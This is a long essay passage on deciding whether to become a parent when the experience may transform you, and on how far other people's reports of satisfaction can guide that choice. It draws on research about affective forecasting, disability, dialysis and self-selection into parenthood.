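An argument from the philosopher Sarah Moss, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supports Paul better. Suppose that half of all women who have given birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who declined an epidural do. A woman who may decline one doesn't know that her own chance of finding birth miraculous is 50 percent. Ana is in a harder position, because she may not know which of her traits matter. This is a good reason to deny that Ana knows the odds, but a weaker reason to deny that she can estimate them, and an expected-value calculation needs only a reasonable estimate.

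The vampires all agree, so variation among their reports can't be a reason to distrust them. Nor did they all want to change. Dougherty and colleagues quote Paul's description of a vegetarian neighbour, a practising Buddhist, who was bitten against her will and now loves being a vampire too. This is about as good as evidence gets for predicting how you would feel after the bite. The bite has changed the vampires' preferences, whereas visiting the closet presumably changes nobody's. Paul's remaining objection is that the vampires judge by standards you don't yet share. That bears on the authority premise, but it doesn't make the prediction inaccurate.

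Paul similarly finds it bizarre to say that Anne, who has always thought a child would make her miserable, should have one because survey results favour it. Dougherty and colleagues reply that this would be an ordinary change of mind, with Anne revising a forecast in light of evidence against it. Their reply works if Anne was only forecasting, but if she was also expressing a wish not to be a mother, other mothers' happiness doesn't show that the wish was mistaken.

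### Tying one person's scale to another's

Even if Ana trusts her sister, she still has to turn the report into a number of her own. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs has pointed out that another person's utility number means nothing to you until you have tied two points on your scale to theirs. Utility is the measure of value that goes into an expected-value calculation, and its zero and its unit are arbitrary, like those of a thermometer. "It's 30 degrees" is uninformative to someone who doesn't know whether the thermometer shows Celsius or Fahrenheit. The freezing and boiling points of water are enough to convert one into the other. For two people, the conversion has the form

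Ana's number = a × sister's number + b,

where a is positive, and it takes two shared points to find a and b.

Suppose the sister gives motherhood 80, living with a partner but no children 60, and living alone 30. Ana has lived both of the childless lives and gives them 7 and 4. Then 7 = 60a + b and 4 = 30a + b, so a is 0.1, b is 1, and the sister's 80 becomes a 9 for Ana. If Ana could match only the 60 to her 7, the 80 could become any number above 7. The exact number matters because motherhood might go badly. With the chances Ana used earlier, 70 percent for a contented life as a mother and 30 percent for a strained one, raising contented motherhood from 8 to 9 raises the expected value of having a child from 6.8 to 7.5, which is more than the 7 she gives living with a partner but no children.

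Verbal ratings only partly avoid the problem. Everybody knows roughly what "wonderful" means, but Paul objects that a word like "delicious" doesn't convey how intense the pleasure is. Dougherty and colleagues admit that Mary, in their example, can't tell how much value to expect from a fruit that her pen pal calls the "king of fruits". Words are good at separating what people love from what they hate, which is enough for judging torture. "I would never go back" doesn't have to be converted to the listener's scale, because it compares two lives on the speaker's own, but it shows only which life the speaker prefers, not by how much.

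Ana can learn the size of the difference from a verbal answer if it concerns a gamble. Suppose the sister says she would be indifferent between the certainty of living with a partner but no children and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of motherhood and a 40 percent chance of living alone. Ana can substitute her own values, 7 for living with a partner but no children and 4 for living alone, and solve 7 = 0.6x + 0.4 × 4, which again gives 9 for motherhood. She needs no numbers from the sister's scale because the comparison includes both of the shared points.

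This method assumes that Ana would be indifferent to the same gamble, and that motherhood hasn't changed how the sister sees the two childless lives. If the sister now sees life without children as rather empty and rates it 45 instead of 60, the method converts her 80 to 14. Her view of motherhood is the same, but one of the shared points has moved. Verbal ratings avoid this problem when the question is whether one life is better than another, but not when the question is how much better, where it goes unnoticed. A scale from 0 to 10 defines its two fixed points with words such as "very happy", and an experience can change what people mean by those words.

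### What a stranger's report is worth

People may also fail to use testimony that would help them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks that we overrate our power to imagine other lives and so dismiss good evidence, as when a family doesn't believe a depressed relative. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues found similar overconfidence in two experiments published in Science in 2009. They were studying surrogation, which means predicting your own reaction to an event from the reaction of someone who has been through it.

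In the first experiment, women at university each went on a five-minute speed date with a male student. Beforehand, each woman saw either the man's profile or only another woman's rating of how much she had enjoyed her date with him. She predicted how much she would enjoy the date and rated her enjoyment afterwards. The women who saw only the rating predicted more accurately. Time reports that 33 women took part, but the comparison covered 25, presumably because the others only supplied ratings. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, the second experiment, with 88 students, concerned feedback from peers. Students who knew only how another student had reacted to an evaluation predicted their own reaction better than students who had information about the evaluation itself.

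Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* says that using another person's report makes an accurate prediction 30 to 60 percent more likely. But predictions on a rating scale are usually judged by their distance from the later rating, since few are simply right or wrong. If the figure refers to that distance, a typical error of 20 points on a 100-point scale would shrink to between 8 and 14 points. One of the experiments had only 25 women, so the true gain could be well outside 30 to 60 percent.

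Participants expected the opposite result. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, report that 75 percent of the women thought information about the man would give them the better forecast. Independent judges made the same mistake. According to Time, people still preferred to rely on their own predictions after learning how poor those predictions had been.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), Gilbert concludes that knowing how much someone else enjoyed an experience is more useful than knowing anything about the experience itself. That can't hold for every experience, because it depends on how much people agree. Suppose that a woman's enjoyment of a date is the sum of the man's general appeal, which varies between men with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 20 points, and her personal reaction to him, which varies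 with one of 10. Another woman's rating of the same man then predicts her enjoyment with a typical error of √(10² + 10²), or 14 points, because both women's personal reactions contribute to it. Predicting the average rating for every date has an error of √(20² + 10²), or 22. If appeal instead varies by 10 points and personal reactions by 20, the other woman's rating has an error of 28, while the average still has an error of 22 and is the better predictor.

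A 2006 experiment by Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson suggests why people predict their feelings badly when they rely on imagination. As Walsh and Ayton describe it, one group received a prize, did a tedious task and then reported how they felt. A second group, about to do the same, predicted how they would feel. Those who knew what the prize was predicted wrongly, arguably because they pictured the prize and forgot about the task. Those who had only one earlier participant's report predicted accurately, because the report already reflected the tedium.

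### When people have both a report and a description

Ana will never have only a report, since she already knows a good deal about what parents do all day. Walsh and Ayton compared the two kinds of information by giving people a report, a description, or both. In the first of their five studies, 591 respondents, mostly students, imagined learning that they had kidney disease and predicted their happiness a year later on a scale from 1 to 9. Ten patients had rated their happiness at 6.5 on average. The respondents rated their own current happiness at about 6.8.

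| What respondents received | Predicted happiness | Distance from the patients' 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The patients' average only | 5.69 | 0.81 |
| A description of the disease and dialysis only | 3.83 | 2.67 |
| Both | 4.36 | 2.14 |

Predictions based on the report alone were about 70 percent closer to the patients' rating than predictions based on the description. Adding the report to the description closed only 20 percent of the gap. Respondents used the patients' experience, but gave much more weight to what they pictured when they read about dialysis.

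Prior beliefs about kidney disease don't explain this. In another study, Walsh and Ayton invented an illness called piciloma and told respondents that ten sufferers had an average happiness of 3, 5 or 7. Raising the average from 3 to 7 raised predictions by 1.9 points when respondents knew nothing else about the illness, but by only 0.8 when they also read a short list of symptoms. Respondents gave the reports no more weight when they came from a thousand sufferers instead of ten, so worry about a small sample wasn't the reason. A finer, 21-point scale made no difference either. Walsh and Ayton suggest that people discount the reports because they think they are different from others. Respondents discounted the reports just as much when predicting the happiness of someone close to them, so this explanation requires that they see their partners and friends as different too.

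These studies show how people use reports, but they can't show that using them makes forecasts more accurate, because none of the respondents developed kidney disease and piciloma is fictional. Walsh and Ayton treat the patients' 6.5 as the right answer because they have no grounds to think that respondents would experience the disease differently. Their reasoning relies on the likeness premise and also assumes that a patient and a healthy student mean the same thing by 6.5. A respondent who doubted either assumption had some reason to discount the number.

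### From a five-minute date to a child

Gilbert's participants did live through the event they had predicted, so his results are the better evidence that reports work. They are hard to extend to Ana, though, because the women in his study were similar students, and each had a report about the same man she was going to meet. Ana's sister has raised Leo, but Ana would be raising a different child. In *The Transformative Experience*, a talk to a group of scientists, Paul (2014) argues that what a parent's attachment is like depends largely on the particular child. In the dating example, a stranger's rating of a different man would have an error of 32 points, compared with 22 from using the average. So unless Ana's sister resembles her closely, Ana should trust the average of many parents more than her sister's report, though she could learn little from that average about the child she would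 have.

A five-minute date is also unlikely to change what a woman wants from a man, so she rates it by the same standards she used to predict it. The dating study therefore can't show whether other people's reports are still a good guide when an experience changes a person's values, as parenthood can. The women went on the date whatever they had predicted, whereas most parents chose to have children. The stranger's rating described a date as long as the woman's own, but a mother's report may come from a sleepless first year or from the decade after her children have left home. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that researchers may have to follow people over time to capture lasting changes like those parenthood brings.

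Parents' reports may improve Ana's forecast by more than a stranger's rating improved the students' forecasts. The students had presumably met plenty of men before and could imagine a conversation with one. If Paul is right that a childless person can't imagine motherhood, Ana's imagination is a much weaker guide, and even a fairly inaccurate report could be a better one. Her forecast would still be less accurate than the students', but the speed-dating results don't show by how much. The experiments do give her a reason to distrust her own reluctance to rely on parents' reports, since most of the women who would have predicted better with a stranger's rating thought they would do better without it.

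## What reports of satisfaction measure after illness and disability

The first premise of the imputation argument is that reports are accurate. Researchers have examined this premise most closely in people who are ill or disabled, because these people often rate their lives much higher than healthy people expect.

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 percent described their quality of life as good or excellent. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* cites an earlier study in which more than 70 percent of stroke survivors, most of them with some remaining disability, rated their health as good or excellent. People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but have lost almost all movement. According to *Understanding the Psychological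 Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023), they report a better quality of life than their relatives and caregivers assume.

The gap is especially wide for severe spinal cord injuries. *Quality of life following spinal cord injury* (1994) compares the answers of 153 emergency nurses, technicians and doctors with those of 128 survivors of such injuries. Only 18 percent of the staff imagined they would be glad to be alive after such an injury, but 92 percent of the survivors were glad. Of the staff, 17 percent expected an average or better quality of life, and 86 percent of the survivors reported one.

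Survivors who say they are glad to be alive are comparing life after the injury with death. Their answer matters to a doctor deciding whether to resuscitate someone, but it doesn't show that they value life with paralysis as much as life without it. Doctors' general pessimism may also be partly right. Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues found in *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* that 82.4 percent of 714 American doctors thought people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people. That could be true on average even if most disabled people live well.

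Some researchers doubt that there is a paradox. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* followed Australians with disabilities over time, and Griffith University's summary concludes that the paradox did not really hold up, because people with fewer or milder disabilities scored higher. But the scores came from a preference-based index of health, which typically asks about things like pain and mobility, then subtracts points for each problem according to how much people would give up to avoid it. Someone who can't climb stairs gets a lower score however content she is, so the result doesn't contradict what Albrecht and Devlieger's interviewees said about their lives.

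### Four explanations for the gap

Suppose a patient rates her life 7 out of 10, but healthy people predict she would rate it 4. At least four explanations are possible, and several could be true at once.

| Explanation | What happened | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | She felt terrible at first and now feels much better | Record her mood during ordinary days and compare it with the mood of similar healthy people |
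| Changed use of the scale | She feels as bad as they predicted, but now saves low numbers for worse things | Ask patients and healthy people to rate the same unrelated things |
| Changed priorities | She used to care most about her career and now cares most about her friends | Ask what matters to her before and after, and what she would give up to be healthy again |
| Failure to imagine adapting | Healthy people picture the first weeks and assume that every later week is the same | Prompt them to think about adapting and see whether their predictions rise |

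Psychologists use "response shift" for a change, caused by the event being rated, in how someone uses a scale or in what she counts as important. Suppose patients rate their satisfaction at 7 and healthy people predict a 4. If the patients use the scale differently, taking their 7 at face value is misleading. If their priorities have changed, the 7 is accurate, but by standards that the listener may not share. Healthy people's failure to imagine adapting explains only why their 4 is too low, and only if patients do adapt.

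### Moods recorded through the day

Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tested whether 49 people with kidney failure who needed a machine to filter their blood three times a week had adapted to their condition. They matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times, usually once in every 90 minutes of the day. At each beep, they rated how they had felt just before it, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Such ratings depend little on memory, and a patient would have to hide unhappiness about 40 times to distort the average.

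The patients' average mood was 0.70 and the healthy people's was 0.83. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, although with so few people the true gap could be as large as about 0.3. The healthy participants predicted that their average mood on dialysis would be −0.38, which is on the unpleasant side of neutral. They put their own typical week at 0.67, so they expected dialysis to lower their mood by 1.05 points, far more than the measured gap between the groups. The patients also underestimated how far they had adapted to dialysis. They put their typical week at 0.61 and imagined that it would have been 1.16 if they had never had kidney disease, a difference of 0.55.

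Thirty-five percent of the eligible patients agreed to take part. Riis and colleagues gave a short questionnaire to most of those who declined. The people who answered it put their average mood at 0.74, which suggests that the volunteers weren't unusually cheerful. The study could not include patients who had died or given up treatment.

Some of the healthy participants' pessimism might have come from misreading the question. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, point out that researchers usually ask people to imagine an event and then predict how they will feel "in general". Most participants in their studies took this to mean how they would feel when thinking about the event. In one study, students accurately predicted how they would feel about the result of the 2008 American presidential election, but overestimated how much it would affect their happiness in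 general. Explaining the question more clearly reduced the error in a study of exam grades. Riis and colleagues asked what percentage of a week people would spend in each of five moods, which is harder to misread, so misreading probably explains only part of the 1.05 points.

People seem to underrate life with a disability more because they fail to imagine adapting to it than because they overlook what it leaves unchanged. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes an exercise in which people recalled good and bad events from their own past and considered whether their feelings had faded faster than they would have predicted. Afterwards they rated life with paraplegia or an amputated lower leg more highly. Walsh and Ayton note that exercises reminding people of everything a disability leaves unchanged had little effect.

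However, Coleman (2022) says in *Affective forecasting* that people adapt poorly to chronic pain and mental illness, because these conditions keep drawing their attention. Outsiders tend to wrongly expect people to adapt better to depression than to paraplegia. Ana therefore can't correct her forecasts by assuming that everything turns out better than she imagines.

### Whether a 7 still means a 7

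Riis and colleagues could not rule out that a patient calls "very pleasant" what a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". Loewenstein and Ubel describe a test of this in which people with diabetes or emphysema, and people with neither, rated 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute, an unpleasant boss and quadriplegia. The patients rated these much as the healthy people did and gave a higher rating only to their own illness. Had illness made them more generous raters, they would have rated everything higher. They also ranked their illness as less severe relative to the other circumstances than healthy people did. Stretching or shifting a scale changes the numbers but not their order, so it cannot explain the difference in ranking.

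Smaller distortions do occur. Loewenstein and Ubel report that older people understand "perfect health" differently from younger people and so report less decline than they otherwise would. Raters' own health also influences how they distinguish milder from more severe conditions, according to *It must be awful for them*. If mothers average 7.4 and childless women 7.6, a slight difference in how the two groups use the scale could explain the gap, but it probably couldn't explain a gap of three points. Ratings also predict outcomes that don't depend on how people use the scale. Stroke survivors who rate their health as better tend to recover more function and are more likely to return to work.

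Changed priorities are harder to detect because many patients don't answer the question researchers think they asked. *A Matter of Taste?* describes people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, who took a question about quality of life to be about the good things they still had. They did not weigh these against the bad things or compare their lives with their earlier ones. Constant pain or being unable to communicate lowered their quality of life by leaving less room for anything good. Ana's sister may be doing something similar when she gives her life an 8. Her rating would then measure what is good in her life with Leo, but not whether a life without him would have been better.

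A better test is to ask what patients would give up to be healthy. If they no longer cared about the health they had lost, they would give up nothing. Researchers asked people with a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, to imagine that they had ten years to live. Loewenstein and Ubel report that the median patient would give up 18 months to have normal bowel function for the rest. Under this method, called the time trade-off, life with a colostomy is worth (120 − 18)/120, or 0.85 of a healthy life. In an older study, many dialysis patients would have given up more than half their remaining years for normal kidneys.

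Patients in near-normal moods are still willing to give up a great deal to be well. After an exercise about past events, healthy people rated life with a disability higher, but the number of years they would trade or the risk of death they would accept to avoid it didn't change significantly. Loewenstein and Ubel think this is because people care about things that mood does not reflect, such as the range of activities open to them and whether their lives have meaning. Parenthood may show the opposite pattern. In a study they cite, people reported being happier while shopping for groceries than while spending time with their children, but most parents would still choose their children over more shopping.

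### Current patients and former patients

Someone considering a colostomy could ask people who have one or people who used to have one. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 195 colostomy patients, 100 of whom had since had an operation to restore normal bowel function, and 567 members of the public. The former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as little as the public did.

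Former colostomy patients may be unreliable witnesses even though they have lived both with and without a colostomy. Smith and colleagues suspect that they did not remember the experience accurately and instead applied a theory of what a colostomy must do to a person's life. Research on kidney transplants makes this plausible. Coleman describes a study in which transplant patients remembered their quality of life before the transplant as much lower than they had reported at the time.

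The former patients' low ratings could also be accurate reports of an experience that permanent patients never have. Coleman describes people with a reversible ostomy (the type of operation that includes colostomies) who were less satisfied with their lives than people whose ostomy was permanent. This is probably because someone who expects to recover waits for that instead of settling into the life she has. Or getting normal function back may have shown the former patients how much they had missed it.

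Current patients know their present lives but are poor judges of the alternative. The dialysis patients estimated that their mood in good health would average 1.16, but healthy people's average was 0.83. Researchers can avoid both problems by asking each group to rate only its present life and then calculating the difference. Ana would then compare mothers' and childless women's ratings of their present lives. A woman of 60 who describes her children's infancy is in much the same position as a former patient.

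The difference between patients' and healthy people's reports measures the effect of an illness only if the two groups were alike before it. Riis and colleagues could match kidney patients with healthy people fairly easily because kidney failure is rarely a choice.

### Whose ratings health agencies use

Health agencies that decide which treatments to fund have to choose whether to use values from patients or from the general public. Many of them measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which multiply the length of a person's life by a value from 0 (as bad as being dead) to 1 (full health). The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which appraises treatments for England, uses both groups. Patients describe their own health on a standard questionnaire, and members of the public value each description by saying how much life they would give up to avoid it. In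 its 2003 guidelines, Sweden's pharmaceutical benefits agency instead preferred values from people living with the condition.

Using the public's ratings instead of patients' can considerably change the value assigned to a treatment. Riis and colleagues cite a 1978 study in which dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 and healthy people estimated it at 0.39. Ten years on dialysis are worth 5.6 QALYs by the patients' ratings and 3.9 by the public's. A transplant that gave a patient those ten years in full health instead would add 4.4 QALYs by the patients' ratings and 6.1 by the public's. An agency that uses the public's ratings therefore places 30 percent less value on keeping a patient alive on dialysis, and 39 percent more on curing her, than one that uses the patients' ratings.

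Neither set of ratings is obviously the right one. The public pays for the treatments and anyone may need them, but its ratings reflect an expectation of misery that most patients don't experience. Patients know the condition, but if agencies measured only their moods, preventing paraplegia would seem hardly worth the money. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that policymakers must combine measures of mood with measures of preference, in proportions that depend on the decision. Ana has less reason to consult the public, since she isn't spending its money, but she does have reason to ask mothers what they would give up as well as how they feel.

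### Memory, justification and regret

Even sincere people misreport long experiences because of how memory works. People who have just had a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, judge the pain by its worst point and the last few minutes. Coleman notes that patients did not remember longer examinations as more painful. Similarly, a mother might remember a hard first year by its worst night and how it ended, and barely register its length.

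Illness can also change how people remember their moods. The dialysis patients accurately recalled their average mood over the week they were beeped to report it, at 0.70. Healthy people recalled an average of 0.60, although theirs had been 0.83. A researcher who relied on recall would have concluded that the patients were happier.

Faulty memory can also look like response shift. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* compares the change in older hospital patients' health calculated from ratings recorded at the time with the change the patients perceived. The two differed by 0.363 on average, on a scale where 0.081 is the smallest difference that matters to a patient. After the researchers adjusted for recall errors, the difference was 0.021. With migrants, researchers can check recollections of the old life against reports from people who lost a visa lottery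 and stayed behind.

Patients may also have reasons to exaggerate their satisfaction. Riis and colleagues suggest that some want to please the people who care for them, or fear losing support if they complain. Loewenstein and Ubel looked for this in a telephone survey of people with Parkinson's disease. Half were told that the call came from the clinic that treated them, and half that it came from university researchers surveying people in the area. Both groups reported the same life satisfaction. This is good evidence that patients do not deliberately exaggerate for their doctors, but the experiment could not detect exaggeration that patients themselves believe.

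People who chose their situation have more reason to tell themselves such a story. Ana's sister chose to have a child, can't undo the choice, and would find it painful to think she had been wrong. The ostomy study suggests that permanence helps people adapt. If that applies to parents, the sister's contentment is real, but she might have felt some of it after any permanent choice, including the colleague's choice to remain childless.

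A mother who regrets having children may keep quiet because her children could find out. Survey researchers can estimate how common such regret is with a list experiment. They show half the respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many are true. The other half see the same four statements and "I regret having children". If the first group averages 2.10 and the second 2.22, about 12 percent of the second group regret it, and nobody has had to admit it individually. The method can't show whether Ana's sister feels regret, and it misses any regret that a mother has not admitted to herself.

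### What a usable report contains

To predict her own rating from someone else's 8, Ana would also need to know the exact question and its scale, how long ago the change took place, and whether the person is still living with it. Research collected by the Independent Living Institute suggests that people who have had longer to adjust to a disability tend to be more satisfied with their lives. The sister should rate her life as it is this week, preferably repeating the rating in other weeks, and leave the comparison with a childless life to someone who can measure both.

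The other woman's report should also include a rating that she recorded before she became pregnant, since she may not remember it correctly now. Both women's ratings of a few things they know, such as a month of night shifts or a long commute, would show whether they use the scale the same way. Asking her separately how much she would give up to keep her present life, for example, would show whether what she prefers differs from how satisfied she is. Ana would also want to know who could see the answers.

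A report of this kind might record that the sister rated her life 7 a year before Leo's birth, 5 when he was six months old and 8 now that he is five. She gives a month of night shifts a 3, as Ana does, and she has said in an anonymous survey that she would make the same choice again. Few surveys collect all of this. Annual surveys of the same people come closest, because the earlier ratings are already on record and nobody has to remember them.

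## How self-selection distorts the reports of parents

Even perfectly accurate ratings from thousands of mothers could mislead Ana, because most of those women chose to have children. If people whom parenthood would suit are more likely to become parents, the no-selection premise of the imputation argument fails.

One measure of selection bias is the average response of the people who went through an event minus the average response that everyone else would have had. Nobody can observe the second average, but an invented example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose parenthood would raise the life satisfaction of 600 out of 1,000 childless people by 1 point and lower that of the other 400 by 1 point. If all of them had children, the average change would be (600 − 400)/1,000 = +0.2 points.

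People have some idea of how parenthood would suit them, so 540 of the 600 who would gain have children, but only 100 of the 400 who would lose do. The 640 parents truthfully report an average change of (540 − 100)/640 = +0.69. Of the 360 people without children, 60 would gain and 300 would lose, so their average change would be −0.67. The selection bias is the difference between these averages, nearly 1.4 points.

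Survivorship bias can make the reports even more positive. If half of the 100 unhappy parents stop answering surveys, the average rises to (540 − 50)/590 = +0.83, even though no parent's life has improved.

Ana can't simply use the +0.2 either. By 34, many of the women who most wanted children already have them, so fewer of those still childless would gain from having a child. But Ana is undecided, and many childless women have ruled children out. Her expected change could be anywhere between the parents' +0.69 and the childless people's −0.67.

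### Who becomes a parent

People who go on to have children are often happier to begin with. *Happy People Have Children* (Cetre, Clark and Senik, 2016) uses a German survey that has followed the same people since 1984. It covers people aged 45 to 60, nearly all of whom had finished having children, and at least 23 years of their answers. The 1,153 who became parents had been more satisfied with their lives beforehand than the 270 who never did. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five years before the first birth, when planning a baby may already have made couples happier. Income, education, work and partnership explained only 25 to 30 percent of the difference.

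*Life satisfaction favors reproduction* (Mencarini, Vignoli and colleagues, 2018) found that in seven countries with low birth rates, more satisfied people were also more likely to have a child soon afterwards. For first births alone, it found no clear link in Germany or Russia. The German result is puzzling because it comes from the same survey that Cetre and colleagues used. Satisfaction may affect whether Germans ever have a child more than when they have one, or Cetre and colleagues' comparison with only 270 childless people may have exaggerated the link.

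People also select themselves into parenthood by what they expect from children. Tran, Ivanova and colleagues (2024), in *Transition to Parenthood*, followed 6,850 childless Germans for up to 11 years, during which 1,196 had a child. People whose expected drawbacks were one standard deviation above the average had 23 percent lower odds of becoming parents, and people whose expected rewards were that far above the average had about 20 percent higher odds. *Postponing parenthood to advanced age* describes a Swedish study of 1,000 people in which those who said at 22 that they did not enjoy children had 2.7 times the odds of being childless at 32.

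These findings fit the assumption that people have some idea of how parenthood would suit them, but the invented example may exaggerate how accurate that idea is. Parents in the German study who had expected more rewards and fewer costs were more satisfied with their family lives, but they had been more satisfied before the birth too. Satisfaction with family life rose by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, and the rise did not depend on what people had expected. This suggests that parents are happier people but do not necessarily gain more from children than the childless would. It is weak evidence about the childless, though, because Tran and colleagues could measure the rise only among people who had a child, and those who dreaded parenthood most are largely missing from that group.

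### Three ways to compare parents with childless people

The simplest method, a cross-sectional comparison, is to ask parents and childless people how satisfied they are at the same point in time. *Is Parenthood Contributing to Emotional Wellbeing?* reports such a comparison in ten countries and finds almost no difference between the groups. Cetre and colleagues point out that if some people want children and others don't, and both get their wish, there is no reason to expect either group to be happier. Similar averages therefore don't show that having children makes little difference to people. Suppose that 600 people would rate their lives 8 with children and 7 without, and 400 would rate them 7 with children and 8 without. If everyone gets the life that suits them, both groups average 8, even though each person would have rated the other life one point lower.

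A cross-sectional comparison can also overstate the benefit of children. In the example of 1,000 people, suppose that those who would gain from parenthood rate a childless life 7.5 and those who would lose rate it 7. The parents would then average 8.11 and the childless people 7.08. The difference of 1.03 is five times the true average effect, and 0.34 of it existed before anyone had a child. *Parenthood and life satisfaction in older age* acknowledges that cross-sectional data cannot account for this kind of selection. Adjusting for recorded differences helps, but the result then depends heavily on the adjustment. Cetre and colleagues cite research by Deaton and Stone in which living with a child was associated with higher wellbeing before the researchers adjusted for parents being richer, healthier and more often married, and with lower wellbeing afterwards.

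Self-selection also depends on how much choice people have about becoming parents. Cetre and colleagues found that parents tend to be less satisfied than other people in poor countries and more satisfied in rich ones. The switch comes at a national income of roughly 10,000 to 20,000 dollars per person, depending on the curve they fitted. They attribute this to birth control, which lets people in rich countries have children only if they want them. If half of each group in the example had children regardless of their wishes, parents would report the true average of +0.2. Reports from places with little choice may therefore be less biased, although parents there also have less money, which is a separate source of strain.

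Researchers can remove the initial difference by following the same people over time (a panel study) and comparing each parent with her earlier self. In the example, this gives +0.69. *The parenthood and happiness link*, by Mikucka and Rizzi, makes this comparison with Swiss survey data, using ratings from three or more years before the birth as the starting point. In the year of a first birth, mothers were almost half a point more satisfied on a scale from 0 to 10, and fathers 0.15 points. Within a year or two, both had returned to about where they started. Mothers whose second child was three or four were about 0.2 points below their starting point.

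A before-and-after comparison still mixes the effect of the child with the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. People often have a first child when a relationship has become secure or a career has started to go well, and surveys seldom record how secure a relationship feels. The comparison also covers only parents, so the +0.69 is right for them but doesn't apply to childless people who would lose a point by having a child.

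A third method, matching, tries to pair each parent with a childless person who was just like them before the birth. In *The Role of Family Orientations in Shaping the Effect of Fertility*, Balbo and Arpino (2016) used a British survey to estimate each person's chance of having a first child, or propensity score. They based the estimate on age, sex, health, income, education, work, marital status, recent happiness and six questions about family attitudes, such as whether a young child suffers if the mother works. They then compared each parent with childless people who had nearly the same score two years before the birth.

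On a scale from 1 to 7, parents were 0.20 points more satisfied than their matches while the child was under four, but only 0.04 points more satisfied when the child was between four and eleven, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Among mothers of young children, the difference varied with their views of family life, which an average for all mothers would not show. Those with traditional views were 0.41 points more satisfied than their matches, while those with the most egalitarian views were only 0.02 points more satisfied.

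Balbo and Arpino could not match people on life satisfaction, however, because the survey had not asked about it in its early years. They instead used a question about whether people had recently been happier or less happy than usual, so a woman who is always content could be matched with one who is always gloomy if both answered "same as usual". The future parents were already 0.25 points ahead of their matches in the year before the birth. Balbo and Arpino interpret this as happy anticipation, but some of it could be the lasting difference that Cetre and colleagues found, in which case the 0.20 is too high.

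Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Long-term psychological study* describes another matched comparison, in which Laura Buchinger and colleagues followed 562 Germans for an average of 25 years. The researchers compared the half who became parents with childless people who had been similar in social circumstances, finances, occupation and health. The two groups were equally satisfied with their lives from young adulthood to retirement. Among the childless women, those who had considered children a central goal in their twenties had worse mental health than those who had not, which suggests that childlessness suits some people better than others.

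| Comparison | Result in the invented example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Parents and childless people at one time | +1.03 | Parents were happier already and gain more from children |
| Parents before and after the birth | +0.69 | Other changes come with the birth, and childless people might respond differently |
| Parents and childless people matched on how parenthood would suit them | +1 for some, −1 for others | Researchers may not have recorded the traits that matter |

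The real studies' results differ partly because, like the invented results, they estimate different quantities, and partly because the studies cover different countries and ages of child. Their long-run results differ less. The Swiss, British and second German studies all suggest that after a few years the average parent of one child is about as satisfied as she would otherwise have been. This finding applies to people who had children, most of whom wanted them.

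Even a very close match can mislead. Kohler and colleagues, whose work Balbo and Arpino cite, compared twins and found that a first child makes parents happier. Twins share much of their upbringing, and identical twins share their genes, but only pairs in which exactly one twin has a child contribute to the comparison. Suppose the 1,000 people in the example are 500 pairs of twins, that both twins in a pair would respond to parenthood in the same way, and that each decides separately whether to have a child. Among the 300 pairs who would gain, 90 percent of people have children, so exactly one twin does in about 54 pairs. Among the 200 pairs who would lose, 25 percent of people have children, so exactly one twin does in about 75 pairs. The comparison then yields (54 − 75)/129 = −0.16, a loss, although the true average is a gain.

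### People who have left the group

Someone who wants to know what life with two children is like will ask parents of two. *Parental Well-being Surrounding First Birth as a Determinant of Further Parity Progression* reports on 2,016 Germans who had a first child, 1,163 of whom later had a second. In the year after the first birth, satisfaction was 0.08 points below its earlier level among those who later had a second child and 0.18 points below among those who stopped at one. The difference is small, but it means that parents of two are disproportionately people for whom the first child went well.

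Surveys lose people too. In the German survey, people who are about to drop out report lower life satisfaction than those who stay, though this seems to be partly because people who are tired of interviews give lower ratings. Mikucka and Rizzi cite evidence that dropout from the Swiss survey is largely random, so the example, which halves the number of unhappy parents, is probably much more extreme than a well-run study. Survey organisations also give more weight to groups that answer less often, such as the young, to correct for missing people. Dutwin, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychological and Personality-Based Underpinnings of Survey Nonresponse*, tested how well this works among 5,818 Americans. Of 20 psychological traits, 14 predicted how often people took part in surveys, and 8 still did after the researchers allowed for age, sex, ethnicity, education and region. They did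 not measure life satisfaction, but their results give little reason to assume that the usual weights correct for differences in it.

Someone who asks around, instead of using a survey, has no list of the people who have left. Imagine that 100 people retrain as teachers, and 60 of them like the work. Five years later, 54 of those 60 are still teaching, but only 10 of the 40 who dislike it are. A newcomer who asks around the staff room will find that 54 of 64 teachers, or 84 percent, like their work. On a forum for former teachers, only 6 of 36 would say they had liked it. *Parenthood Penalty in Russia* (2025) reports that working mothers' job satisfaction did not fall after they had another child, but perhaps only because the women who liked their jobs were the ones who kept them. Migrants who return home also disappear from surveys in the host country, so a prospective migrant who asks only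 those who stayed will miss many of the disappointed.

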